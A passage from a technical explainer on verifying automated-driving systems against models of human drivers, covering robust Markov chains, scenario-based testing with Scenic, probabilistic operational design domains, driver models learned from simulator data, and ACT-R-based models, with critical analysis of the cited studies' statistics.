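The left-hand side measures how well f explains the observations, and a lower β admits more distributions. Suppose the original row came from 100 independent observations, with counts of 40, 50 and 10. At 95% confidence, the likelihood set excludes the row 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 that produced the worst case above. Ranges fitted to the same observations would admit this row because each number is plausible by itself, but together the three numbers explain the data too poorly. The likelihood set still contains the row 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, which failed the four-second requirement earlier, so the requirement is still not met.

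The modeller chooses the confidence level, and that choice matters more as the table grows. If a model has 100 rows estimated separately at 95% confidence, the chance that all the true rows lie inside their sets is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. To have 95% confidence in the whole table, the modeller must estimate each row at about 99.95%. The observations must also be independent, so a hundred consecutive seconds from one driver don't count as a hundred independent observations. Researchers have fitted convex Markov chains to data from drivers in a simulator, where the number of volunteers limits the number of independent observations.

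### How quickly a computer can find the worst case

A convex set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so a verifier cannot try them one by one. If the set is defined by intervals, checking its corners is enough, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (2013), Puggelli, Li and colleagues showed how to avoid listing the corners. PCTL is a temporal logic with probabilities, and the takeover requirement is a PCTL formula.

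Their method for requirements without a deadline starts with an unknown x_s for each state, standing for the greatest probability of reaching the unsafe states. It looks for the smallest values that satisfy

x_s ≥ Σ f(s′) x_s′ for every action and every candidate f

with x_s fixed at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 in states that can never lead to them. There are infinitely many of these conditions. Puggelli and colleagues first replace them with one condition per state and action, which requires x_s to be at least the maximum of the sum over all candidates. They then use duality, a standard technique in optimisation, to turn each maximum into a minimum over a few additional unknowns. What remains is one convex optimisation problem, which existing software can solve to any chosen accuracy. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the formula, meaning that it grows no faster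 than a fixed power of that size.

The theorem requires each row's uncertainty to be independent of every other row's, a property called rectangularity. A transition that is impossible for one candidate must also be impossible for all the others. The optimisation problem must stay convex after the dual step, which Puggelli and colleagues prove for intervals, likelihood sets and ellipsoids. Properties with deadlines take more computation to check. Squaring an ordinary Markov chain's table of probabilities ten times advances the chain 1,024 steps, but here the table may change at every step, so the computation needs 1,024 rounds.

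Rectangularity is a doubtful assumption for people. A tired driver may be slow both to look up and to take the wheel, but a rectangular model also allows a driver who is as slow as possible at one and as fast as possible at the other. Ignoring the link only adds behaviour, so any property verified in the rectangular model still holds when the link is included, though a reported violation may be spurious. Keeping the link makes the computation harder. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) reviews results that justify the step-by-step recursion when states are independent of each other, even if the actions within a state are linked. When different states share an unknown, as they do for the tired driver, even evaluating a fixed controller is NP-hard in general, according to Suilen and colleagues.

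Synthesising a controller is also harder than checking an existing one. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies rectangular models with a discounted reward, which gives later steps less weight. Finding a given controller's worst case takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some controller can guarantee a given reward is at least as hard as solving parity games, which are infinite two-player games with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

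Puggelli and colleagues also tested how much small uncertainties matter. In one network protocol, four computers decide jointly by tossing coins, and a setting controls how far a shared counter must move before they decide. With fair coins, raising this setting brings the minimum probability that all four choose a given value closer to 0.5. If one computer's coin can deviate by 1% from fair, raising the setting soon lowers that probability instead. In a protocol for assigning network addresses, uncertainty about lost messages raised the worst-case probability of missing a deadline up to tenfold.

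State explosion remains the practical limit. The software took 22 minutes on a model with 1.3 million states and transitions, and did not finish one with 14 million within an hour. Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál (2014), in *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs*, reduce such models by merging states that behave alike. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the amount of uncertain branching, which they found can be small even in large models.

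### Programs that generate scenes

A table of states works better for modelling a driver with three states than a street with buildings, weather and moving traffic. Scenic is a programming language for describing such complex environments. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, which are arrangements of objects and people. A program for a traffic jam might specify a distribution for the distances between cars and place the jam on a random three-lane road in a city. Other software samples scenes from the program, simulates each one and checks the result against a formal specification.

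Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic to test a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed. The pedestrian waited, walked at one metre a second, hesitated in the road and then continued. The researchers varied how long the pedestrian waited, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The simulator reproduced a test site in California, where the researchers then repeated selected cases with the real car and a pedestrian dummy. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe.

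When this method finds a failure, it gives engineers a concrete scene they can replay, but more than a third of the scenes that were unsafe in simulation did not produce unsafe behaviour in the real car. Finding no failure shows only that the sampled scenes were safe in simulation, and a few of those scenes were unsafe on the track.

The researchers chose the probabilities in this experiment. They made the wait equally likely to take any value between 7 and 15 seconds, and they picked the three quantities to suit the equipment on the track. These choices are reasonable for finding failures, but they are not evidence of how often pedestrians behave this way. Suppose the car fails whenever the wait is between 10 and 11 seconds. The program would give a failure rate of one in eight, but if half of all real pedestrians stepped out during that second, the true rate would be one in two.

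### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Simulating a whole car treats it as a black box, even when engineers could prove that some of its parts work. ScenicProver, built on Scenic, divides the system into components and gives each a contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Engineers can support a contract with a machine-checked proof, simulations or an outside assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. ScenicProver combines the evidence and records where each piece came from.

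Vin and colleagues tried this on an automatic emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings, which never falls outside the range between the radar and laser readings, so it is accurate whenever both of those are. This proves that the distance measurement is accurate in every scene that meets both conditions. These scenes made up 35% of the distribution, so the software could run all its simulations on the other 65%.

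After eight hours, this method gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, at 99.8% confidence. Eight hours of testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55%, which the new method passed within 15 minutes. In a second case study, a drone had to fly along a wall in wind without getting too close. The guaranteed conditions covered 53% of scenes. Eight hours of simulation gave a lower bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for ordinary testing, both at 99.9% confidence.

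The braking result allows for a violation in up to about one scene in eighteen, which is much too often for a real car. It is a lower bound on the probability of avoiding a violation, so the true probability may be higher. More testing could raise the bound, but the assumptions limit how far. Vin and colleagues simply assumed that full braking slows the car as expected with probability at least 99%. Their rule for combining components adds up the possible failures, so this assumption alone lowers the bound by one percentage point, however long the simulations run.

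The sensor guarantees were also assumptions, and the chances of sensor failure came from simple simulated errors, not measurements of real devices. The Scenic program determined how often good conditions occurred. If distance measurement never fails in good conditions and works in 93% of other scenes, it works 95.5% of the time when 35% of scenes have good conditions. In a rainier place where 10% do, it works 93.7% of the time. Vin and colleagues guarantee only the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

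Neither case study has a person sharing control. A contract for the driver might guarantee that the driver will take over within five seconds if the request is audible. Engineers cannot prove this by analysing code, as they might for a software component, so they would have to test whether people meet the guarantee or assume that they do.

### A probability distribution over the ODD

Most descriptions of an ODD contain no probabilities. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) expresses an ODD in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple, so that software can check it. Its example accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The format can include probabilities, but someone has to enter them by hand. An ODD without probabilities is a nondeterministic model, because it specifies which conditions can occur but not how often.

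In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that this is not enough to test systems based on machine learning. He gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy should be 90.7%. Combinatorial testing has the same problem because it ignores how common each combination is.

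Wiesbrock therefore divides the ODD into classes of situations and gives each class a probability. His main example is automatic train operation, with classes for the track, signals, weather and other traffic. Nobody could specify a probability for every combination by hand, so the modeller specifies how common each value of each factor is and uses simple functions to describe how the factors depend on each other. An algorithm then computes the full distribution, which testers can use to draw new cases or to reweight old results, much as importance sampling does.

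The distribution also determines how much testing is enough. To estimate a failure probability p to within d, Wiesbrock's approximation requires about

n ≥ (z/d)² p

tests, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If about one case in 1,000 fails and the estimate should be accurate to within one in 2,000, this comes to roughly 15,400 tests. A yes then means that the failure rate is acceptably low for this mix of situations. Wiesbrock does not count a single counterexample as grounds for a no, because a system trained on examples will always make some mistakes.

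A system's average failure rate can be acceptable even if the system is dangerous for one group of people. Wiesbrock considers a train that must not miss a person on the track more than once in 10^8 cases. If it misses people with light skin once in 10^10 cases and people with dark skin twice in 10^8, the average over two equal groups is about one in 10^8, which appears to meet the requirement. He concludes that the system must meet the limit for each group separately. The same reasoning applies to takeover requests, where the average could be good even though some drivers respond too slowly.

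The probabilities come from official statistics where these exist and from the modeller's judgement elsewhere. Wiesbrock proposes checking them against observations, but the links between factors are harder to observe than the factors themselves. Suppose it rains during 10% of driving time and drivers are distracted during 20% of it. If the two are independent, they coincide 2% of the time. But drivers might never be distracted in the rain, or always be distracted in it, so the true overlap could be anything from 0% to 10%. A modeller who does not know the link can choose one value and get a single risk figure, or keep the whole range as an uncertainty set and get bounds on the risk.

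## Learning driver models from simulator experiments

Researchers have to observe people driving to replace the invented probabilities in the takeover table with real ones. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) recorded people in a driving simulator at Berkeley, built a convex Markov chain for each driver, and checked each chain's properties with the algorithm of Puggelli and colleagues.

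The practical aim was a car that could determine when to correct its driver. *Semiautonomous Vehicular Control Using Driver Modeling* (2014), which describes the prediction method behind the study, explains that such a car needs a model of its driver because software that treats steering as an arbitrary disturbance can intervene only in a narrow set of circumstances. To predict further ahead, the software cannot assume that the driver might do the worst possible thing at every moment.

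### Recording drivers and grouping their behaviour

The subjects drove four courses in CarSim, a commercial car simulator, and produced over an hour of training data. A phone app prompted them to answer a call or a text while driving. The computer recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds, and a Microsoft Kinect, a camera that tracks the body, recorded the positions of the driver's wrists, elbows and shoulders.

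Sadigh and colleagues assumed that steering depends on the road ahead and on the driver's state, and they used the k-means algorithm to sort the recordings into typical situations. K-means starts with k points as centres and assigns each observation to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its observations and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers choose k but do not have to define the groups beforehand.

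The clustering had two stages. The first produced 50 environment clusters from descriptions of the next four seconds of road, including its edges and curvature, any obstacles and the car's distance from the lane centre. The second divided each of these into three according to the driver's posture over the past two seconds, giving 150 clusters in total. The same stretch of road could therefore fall into different clusters depending on whether the driver had both hands on the wheel or a phone in one hand.

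For every moment in a cluster, the researchers had also recorded the driver's steering over the next 1.2 seconds (40 samples, and roughly a human reaction time). Together, these steering sequences form the prediction for that cluster. A simplified vehicle model, with the speed fixed at about 60 miles an hour, converts each sequence into a path about 32 metres long.

### From paths to transition probabilities

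If the car starts in the centre of the right lane, its path can end in the right lane, in the left lane, or beyond the safe part of the road towards the kerb. The share of a cluster's paths that end in each place becomes a transition probability. For example, if 14 of a cluster's 20 paths ended in the right lane, 4 in the left lane and 2 beyond the safe part of the road, the probabilities would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

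To model a longer manoeuvre, Sadigh and colleagues joined clusters end to end. Their test road ran straight, turned right, turned left and ran straight again. The model has 16 numbered locations, of which seven are unsafe and two mark the end of the manoeuvre. Each of the other seven has an attentive version and a distracted version, with different probabilities. The researchers built the road once with an obstacle just before the right turn and once without.

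The attention labels are based on the position of the driver's arms. A driver with both hands on the wheel counts as attentive, even if looking out of the side window, and a driver holding a phone or texting counts as distracted. Each driver is also assumed to stay in one state for the whole manoeuvre. Sadigh and colleagues left drivers who become distracted partway round the bend to future work.

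### What the verifier found

The four properties use the temporal operator U, for "until". The formula A U B means that A stays true until B becomes true. Each property gives the probability that a driver who remains attentive, or remains distracted, will:

- leave the road,
- finish without swerving,
- finish without leaving the right lane, or
- finish without braking.

The software computed the highest and lowest probability that the uncertainty sets allow, for three subjects, both attention states and both roads.

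All three subjects had a higher worst-case probability of leaving the road when distracted than when attentive, though the size of the difference varied between them. The obstacle also raised the probability of leaving the road for all three. The other properties reflected individual habits. The second subject often ended up in the left lane, while the first and third mostly kept to the right. The first and second braked often, and the third seldom did.

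For one subject, the researchers also compared the verified results with those of a plain Markov chain. The chain gave a significantly lower chance of leaving the road, so they considered it potentially too optimistic. Using simple ranges around each probability raised this chance a great deal, and likelihood sets gave a value in between. They therefore used likelihood sets to compare the three subjects.

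The researchers claim in the abstract that their approach can "correctly predict quantitative information about driver behavior". To support that, they would have had to predict how often each subject would leave the road on new drives, then count how often it happened. They report no such comparison, so their results describe the recorded drives and may not predict new ones.

### What a confidence level of 95% meant

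Uncertainty sets are supposed to make up for limited data, so their size matters. Sadigh and colleagues control it with a number they call the confidence level, CL, which they set to 95% for the comparison of uncertainty models. For an observed probability p, the range is

[CL × p, (2 − CL) × p]

With CL = 95% and p = 0.10, the formula gives a range of 0.095 to 0.105. It does not include the number of observations, so two paths out of 20 and 2,000 out of 20,000 get the same range. A range this narrow would require about 13,800 independent observations at ordinary 95% confidence. With only 20, the observed frequency is always a multiple of 0.05, so none of the ranges the formula could produce would contain a true probability of 0.12.

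The rule works especially badly for rare events. If no path in a cluster leaves the road, p is 0 and the range is 0 to 0, so the verifier treats leaving the road as impossible there. Yet a driver who leaves the road on 14% of paths has a 5% chance of producing 20 safe paths in a row.

The likelihood sets have a different problem. Their size depends on how far β lies below βmax, the largest value that Σ h(s′) log f(s′) can take. Sadigh and colleagues choose β from

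CL = 1 − F(2(βmax − β))

where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each possible next state. In standard statistics, if h holds counts and the sample is large, F(2(βmax − β)) is itself the probability that the set contains the true distribution. This is called coverage, and a 95% confidence set has a coverage of 95%. The formula subtracts it from 1, so CL = 95% gives a coverage of 5%. Three probabilities that add up to 1 have only two degrees of freedom, and with that correction the coverage is about 16%, which is still far below 95%.

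The formula therefore makes the set shrink as CL rises, whereas an ordinary confidence set has to grow. In the published results, the worst-case probability of leaving the road accordingly falls as CL goes from 60% to 99%. CL can measure how far the modeller trusts the data, but it doesn't measure how often the set would contain the truth.

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, the source of the likelihood model, ask the designer to choose β so that the set reaches a desired level of confidence. They define h as proportions that add up to 1, and the expression that Sadigh and colleagues give for βmax also fits proportions. On that reading, the sample size drops out of the likelihood sets too, unless the designer puts it back through β. For the invented cluster in which 2 of 20 paths left the road, the rules give these ranges:

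| Rule | Probability of leaving the road |
|---|---|
| Range formula, CL = 95% | 0.095 to 0.105 |
| Likelihood formula, CL = 95%, h as counts | 0.065 to 0.14 |
| Likelihood formula, CL = 95%, h as proportions | 0.007 to 0.36 |
| Ordinary 95% likelihood set | 0.009 to 0.33 |

With proportions, the set happens to be about the right width for 20 observations, but it would be just as wide for 20,000. The choice of rule can change the verification result. Over four such steps, the worst-case risk of leaving the road is 0.36 with the range formula and 0.80 with the ordinary 95% set, so a requirement that the risk stay below 0.5 would pass only with the range formula.

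### How much driving the model needs

An hour of training data contains 3,000 separate 1.2-second windows, an average of 20 for each of 150 clusters. If that hour came from all the subjects together, each driver's model has fewer windows per cluster.

Hoeffding's bound shows how many are needed. For n independent observations, the chance that the observed frequency differs from the true probability by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To estimate one probability within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the modeller needs

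n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

This works for any true probability. If the true probability is near 0.10, about 140 observations are enough, as calculated earlier, but an hour provides only 20. With 20 observations, Hoeffding's bound guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.30 of the true probability.

Collecting 738 windows for every cluster would take 37 hours of driving per person if the driver visited all the clusters equally often. Reaching 95% confidence that all 150 estimates are within 0.05 at once would take 87 hours. Modelling a single stretch of road takes less driving. Modelling the Berkeley road requires probabilities from at most 14 clusters, and collecting 738 windows for each would take three and a half hours. But the subject would have to drive the same bends repeatedly and would soon know them.

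These figures all assume that the windows are independent, but windows from one drive are not. Starting a new window at every steering sample would give 120,000 windows an hour, or 800 per cluster. That would be enough for Hoeffding's bound if the windows were independent, but neighbouring windows would share 39 of their 40 samples. Even windows that do not overlap can be dependent if they come from the same phone call or bend.

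For distracted driving, the number of distractions may be a better count. In *Experimental Design for Human-in-the-Loop Driving Simulations* (2014), Driggs-Campbell, Bellegarda and colleagues describe a later simulator they built at Berkeley, with a phone app that rings at random every 30 to 60 seconds. At that rate an hour includes about 80 messages, or fewer than two for each of 50 environment clusters.

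Small samples also make it hard to compare attentive and distracted driving. Suppose an attentive driver leaves the road in 2 windows out of 20 and a distracted one in 4 out of 20. With CL = 95%, the range formula gives 0.095 to 0.105 and 0.19 to 0.21, which look clearly different. But if distraction had no effect and six of the 40 windows were unsafe, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in three. The agreement among the three subjects is better evidence, though all three would differ in the expected direction one time in eight by chance. There are other reasons to believe that distraction makes driving worse, but the proof depends on the individual probabilities, which have much weaker support.

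In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) warned that robots can easily endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data.

### What a better simulator can add

Better equipment addresses some of the problems with the recordings. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues report that the simulation's lack of realism was a major complaint from subjects in the earlier experiments. The new simulator tilts, turns and rises to imitate the forces a driver feels. Conductive paint on the steering wheel detects whether a hand is touching it, and glasses can track where the driver is looking, so researchers no longer have to infer attention from the arms alone.

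A simulator also allows experiments that would be unethical on a road, such as asking a subject to text while driving. But even in the simulator, the Berkeley researchers planned to use only animals, vehicles and inanimate objects as obstacles, to avoid distressing the subjects. Data collected this way would include no examples of drivers braking for pedestrians, however long the subjects drove. People may also drive differently in a simulator than on a road.

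### Learning what drivers will not do

Estimating how often drivers take a particular action requires a lot of data. For a worst-case guarantee, the verifier needs only a set of actions that contains nearly everything drivers do in a given situation. This set can be much smaller than the set of all physically possible actions.

Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, give the example of two cars approaching a junction at right angles. Suppose both are 50 metres from the junction, which is 10 metres wide, and the automated car drives at a steady 15 metres a second. It leaves the junction after four seconds. To prove that the other car will not enter before then, the verifier only needs to know that its driver will stay below 12.5 metres a second, not how she chooses her speed below that limit.

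Recordings of real traffic contain no examples of what people would never do, and a learning program needs such examples to learn the limits of human behaviour. Researchers have therefore generated these examples with a falsifier, a program that searches for behaviour that violates a formal specification.

In *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019) wanted to know how hard a driver might brake near a traffic light, so that a car behind could be ready. They took 556 recorded trips through one junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and wrote driving norms with the numbers left blank, such as that drivers stay below some speed, or that they go slowly when close to a light that has been red for a while. They then chose the tightest values that fitted the recordings. The speed limit was 15.6 metres a second, but the fitted upper bound on speed was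 25.5, about 60% higher.

The falsifier then searched for three-second sequences of acceleration and braking that broke these norms and found about 32,000. Sohani and colleagues used these as examples of non-human driving and trained neural networks, separately for green and red lights, to distinguish them from human driving. The networks classified 99.4% to 99.9% of test cases correctly.

That accuracy is weak evidence that the bound is useful. Many of the artificial sequences switched from braking at 6 metres per second squared to accelerating at 3 within half a second, which no real driver does. A network can separate such driving from real driving and still put the boundary almost anywhere in the wide gap between them. Sohani and colleagues suspect that this happened. In two examples, the learned limit on braking was tighter than the physical limit of 10 metres per second squared, but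 in many others the network ruled out nothing that was physically possible.

Chen and colleagues chose more relevant negative examples by using the controller that they wanted to verify. Their method works in rounds:

1. The falsifier looks for actions by the other driver that make the controller violate its specification.
2. The learning program draws a boundary that keeps all the recorded human actions on the allowed side and puts as many of the falsifier's actions as possible on the other side.
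3. The falsifier tries again, using only allowed actions.

The process ends when the falsifier finds nothing or the rounds run out.

The researchers tested the method on an automated car that had to move into a lane ahead of a human driver within a fixed time and without a collision. The human data came from a programme in Ann Arbor that had recorded more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. At first the falsifier easily found violations, because a driver who may accelerate as hard as the vehicle allows can always block the gap. After four rounds, the method had learned a limit on the driver's acceleration that depended on the positions and speeds of the cars, and the falsifier found no more violations. When the researchers removed collision avoidance from the controller, the falsifier found a crash, so the learned limit had not made every controller pass.

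The method also comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the bound uses p features of the situation and has been fitted to N independent recordings. For the basic version with a single boundary, the probability that it wrongly excludes more than a fraction ε of future human actions is at most

Σ C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(N − j), summed from j = 0 to p + 2

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j recordings out of N. With ten features, about 1,940 recordings are enough for 95% confidence that the bound excludes at most 1% of actions. The Berkeley approach would need 738 observations for each of 150 clusters, or about 110,000 in total. The bound needs fewer because one formula covers all situations. However, it does not give the probability of any action inside it, and its usefulness depends on which features the researchers choose.

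The independence assumption is again the weak point, because many of the recorded snapshots come from the same drive. A manoeuvre also spans many snapshots. If a lane change lasts 50 snapshots, a bound that excludes 1% of all snapshots could exclude something the driver does in up to half of all lane changes.

Chen and colleagues describe the lane-change controller as verified, but their falsifier only samples possible behaviour. They also shape the human model to exclude whatever makes the controller fail, subject only to the recorded driving. Some drivers speed up to close a gap, for example, but the method will tend to rule this out unless the data include a driver who did so in a similar situation.

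### Fitting Markov chains to people's choices

Another way to obtain independent observations is to ask many people for a few decisions each. For *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) recruited 206 licensed drivers online, aged 20 to 73, with equal numbers of men and women. The participants looked at computer-generated pictures from behind the wheel of an automated car, read what was happening, and chose what to do, but did not drive.

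There were two stories of three scenes each. In one, another car cut in dangerously from the right on a highway. In the other, the participant's car slowed to 20 kilometres an hour on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. Half the participants saw a simple display, and the others saw one with much more information about what the car had detected and planned. The answers ranged from letting the car continue to taking over, and each corresponded to an SAE level from 0 to 3. The researchers grouped the answers into three states: *Normal* for leaving the car in charge, *Alert* for watching or being ready, and *Takeover*.

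They calculated transition probabilities by counting people. On the highway, 57 participants were in *Alert* in the first scene and 25 of them took over in the second, which gives 43.9%. The chance of being in *Takeover* in the next scene was:

| Current state | Highway, scene 1 to 2 | Highway, scene 2 to 3 | Suburb, scene 1 to 2 | Suburb, scene 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.5% | 35.4% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
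| Alert | 43.9% | 31.7% | 52.9% | 14.8% |
| Takeover | 83.3% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |

Tanevska and colleagues conclude that people rarely give control back, with a 75% to 100% probability of staying in *Takeover*. But in their own figures, the probability is 50% at the end of the suburban story, when drivers knew that the car had slowed down because of the school.

Hoeffding's bound assumes independent samples, so it suits these data better than an hour of one person's driving, because each participant contributes only one transition to each column. The samples are still small. The 57 people in *Alert* are enough to estimate a probability only to within 0.18. The 75% in the suburban column comes from three people out of four, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

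The researchers tested whether simple Markov chains suited the data and consider the models statistically validated, but some of the test results are evidence against this. The transition probabilities changed between the two steps of each story (p = 0.030 on the highway and 0.015 in the suburb), although a simple Markov chain has fixed probabilities. On the highway, a model based on the last two states fitted significantly better than one based only on the present state (p = 0.027).

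Men and women also differed slightly (p = 0.047 and 0.049), while the amount of information on the display made no significant difference. The paper reports eleven significance tests, and if none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 43%. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only the difference between highway and suburb remains significant.

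If the apparent memory on the highway is real, it may come from pooling data from drivers who behave differently. Suppose that half of all drivers respond to every takeover request and the other half respond to none. A Markov chain fitted to the pooled data gives every driver a 0.5 probability of responding to each request, regardless of how they responded to earlier ones. It predicts that 75% of drivers will have taken over after two requests, but the true figure stays at 50% however many requests the car makes. Sadigh and colleagues avoided this error by fitting a separate model to each driver, which is also why they had so little data for each probability.

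## Models built from psychological theory

Recordings cover only situations that somebody has driven, but a driver model built from a psychological theory can run in any scene. The modeller writes down how people see, remember and decide, then runs the simulation as often as the verifier needs. Hundreds of independent observations of one situation then take computing time instead of hours of a volunteer's driving. However, these simulated observations describe people only as well as the theory does.

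### How ACT-R simulates a driver

A cognitive architecture is a software framework with a fixed model of how the mind works in general, to which the modeller adds the knowledge for a particular task. *To Err is Human*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Eiras, 2018), cites a survey that counted about 195 cognitive architectures since the early 1970s. One of the best known is ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), which John R. Anderson first presented in 1983.

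ACT-R has two kinds of memory. Declarative memory holds facts and goals, such as the speed limit or the destination. Procedural memory holds production rules, which link a condition to an action, such as "if the vehicle ahead is slow, try to overtake". The simulation runs in cycles that typically last 50 milliseconds:

1. The perception modules take in information from the simulated scene.
2. The central system selects one production rule that fits the situation.
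3. The rule's action changes the scene, for example by pressing a pedal, or changes the driver's internal state, for example by storing a fact. The next cycle then begins.

This structure limits performance. If a driver needs five rules to notice a gap, read it, encode it, retrieve a response and decide, the reaction takes at least a quarter of a second. Memories also fade, and random noise affects which rule the system selects. A modeller can simulate different people by changing the decay and noise settings.

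Salvucci's *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* presents the driver model that later studies adapted. Its three parts, control, monitoring and decision making, run in turn. The control part steers by two points on the road. A near point, 10 metres ahead, shows whether the car is in the centre of its lane, and a far point shows how the road bends. To change lanes, the model starts steering by the two points in the other lane.

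The control part sets the acceleration from the time headway h, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed:

Δa = k₁ Δh + k₂ (h − h*) Δt

Here h* is the headway the driver wants, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the driver reacts. Suppose the driver wants 1.5 seconds, the headway has fallen from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds in the last half-second, and k₁ is 3 and k₂ is 1 (invented values). The change in acceleration is 3 × (−0.1) + 1 × (−0.3) × 0.5, or −0.45 metres per second squared.

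The monitoring part keeps track of other traffic. In Eiras's version, the driver has a 20% chance in each round of checking one of four areas (ahead or behind, in the left or right lane), so the driver checks any one area about once in twenty rounds. The decision part uses the memories of these checks to choose whether to change lanes.

In *Toward an Integrated Model of Driver Behavior in Cognitive Architecture*, Salvucci, Boer and Liu compared an earlier version of the driver model with people driving on a simulated four-lane highway. The model predicted aspects of their steering and eye movements during lane changes, and of how they managed tasks and made decisions. Many of these predictions came from ACT-R itself and were not built into the driver model. This is the main reason to trust such a model in situations the data don't cover, because a formula fitted to the same recordings could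 have matched them without capturing anything general about people.

### Reducing the driver to a Markov chain

A model checker cannot use ACT-R directly, because ACT-R is a program with continuous quantities and no finite set of states. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) reduces Salvucci's driver model to a Markov chain. The paper studies a two-lane highway with one other vehicle, which drives ahead at a constant speed.

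Eiras kept the number of states low by treating a whole lane change as a single transition in the Markov chain. He could do this because the car moves sideways only to change lanes, and a lane change follows fixed rules once it begins. He simulated the lane changes in advance for each combination of speeds and distance, and stored how long each one took, how far the car travelled, its final speed and whether it crashed. The state needs only the car's position along the road, lane, speed and acceleration, the time, and a marker for whether the driver is controlling the car or making a decision. One scenario from the thesis, with a driver travelling at 30 metres a second and a vehicle 51 metres ahead at 22 metres a second, has 257 states and 295 transitions. Eiras calculated that if he had instead divided a 500-metre road into a grid of 10-centimetre cells, the control part alone would have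 had about 6.9 billion states.

Eiras and his colleagues also replaced the driver's rules for overtaking with a probability, e^(−αh), where h is the time headway. The thesis sets α to 1 for aggressive drivers, 0.6 for average ones and 0.4 for cautious ones. At a headway of two seconds, their probabilities of pulling out each time they decide whether to overtake are 0.14, 0.30 and 0.45, so the cautious driver tends to overtake earliest. Random error in the driver's estimate of the distance changes these figures slightly.

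This formula and the values of α do not come from ACT-R or from data. The random error also replaces the driver's memory and occasional looks at the traffic. Each step lasts one second, as long as twenty ACT-R cycles. The resulting chain is small enough to check partly because it leaves out much of the psychology.

Eiras and colleagues analysed the chain with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. In their main example, the car travels at 25 metres a second and starts 50 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15. PRISM gave a probability of 0.489 that the driver crashes within 500 metres.

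They then added a driver assistance system that can suggest changing lanes, staying in lane or slowing down, and can make small corrections to the acceleration and steering. These options turn the chain into an MDP, and PRISM finds the strategy with the lowest crash probability. In the example, the probability fell to 0.242. Across 100 random scenarios, the median and both quartiles also fell. Another strategy, synthesised to finish the road safely within 21 seconds, raised the median and quartiles of the probability of doing so. Eiras warns that there may be no single strategy that achieves both.

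Much depends on whether drivers take the advice. The model includes a number γ, the probability that the driver follows a suggestion. Otherwise, the driver does whatever he or she would have done anyway. If γ is 0.1, a suggestion to overtake raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37. The thesis compares several designs for an aggressive driver travelling at 30 metres a second, 50 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 22:

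| Assistance | Lowest crash probability |
|---|---|
| Suggestions, followed 10% of the time | 0.29 |
| The same, with acceleration control | about 0.21 |
| The same, with acceleration and steering control | about 0.14 |
| Suggestions, always followed | 0 |

Changing γ from 0.1 to 1 removes every crash, but nobody measured its value. Eiras also used the same method to find the most harmful strategy for an attacker who controlled the assistance. On a slightly shorter road, the attacker could raise this driver's crash probability from 0.39 to 0.53.

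These probabilities are far too high for real drivers. In the example with a probability of 0.489, the car is 50 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, so braking at only 1 metre per second squared would prevent a collision. In another scenario from the thesis, an average driver travelling at 33 metres per second is 35 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, and is certain to crash. Braking at 4.6 metres per second squared would prevent this, but the thesis's code limits braking to 2 metres per second squared. Eiras calls the accuracy and usefulness of the resulting assistance questionable, and the 2019 paper leaves validation against data to future work. Halving the crash probability shows that the synthesis method works on this chain, but it is little evidence that the assistance would help people.

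### Learning an automaton by asking questions

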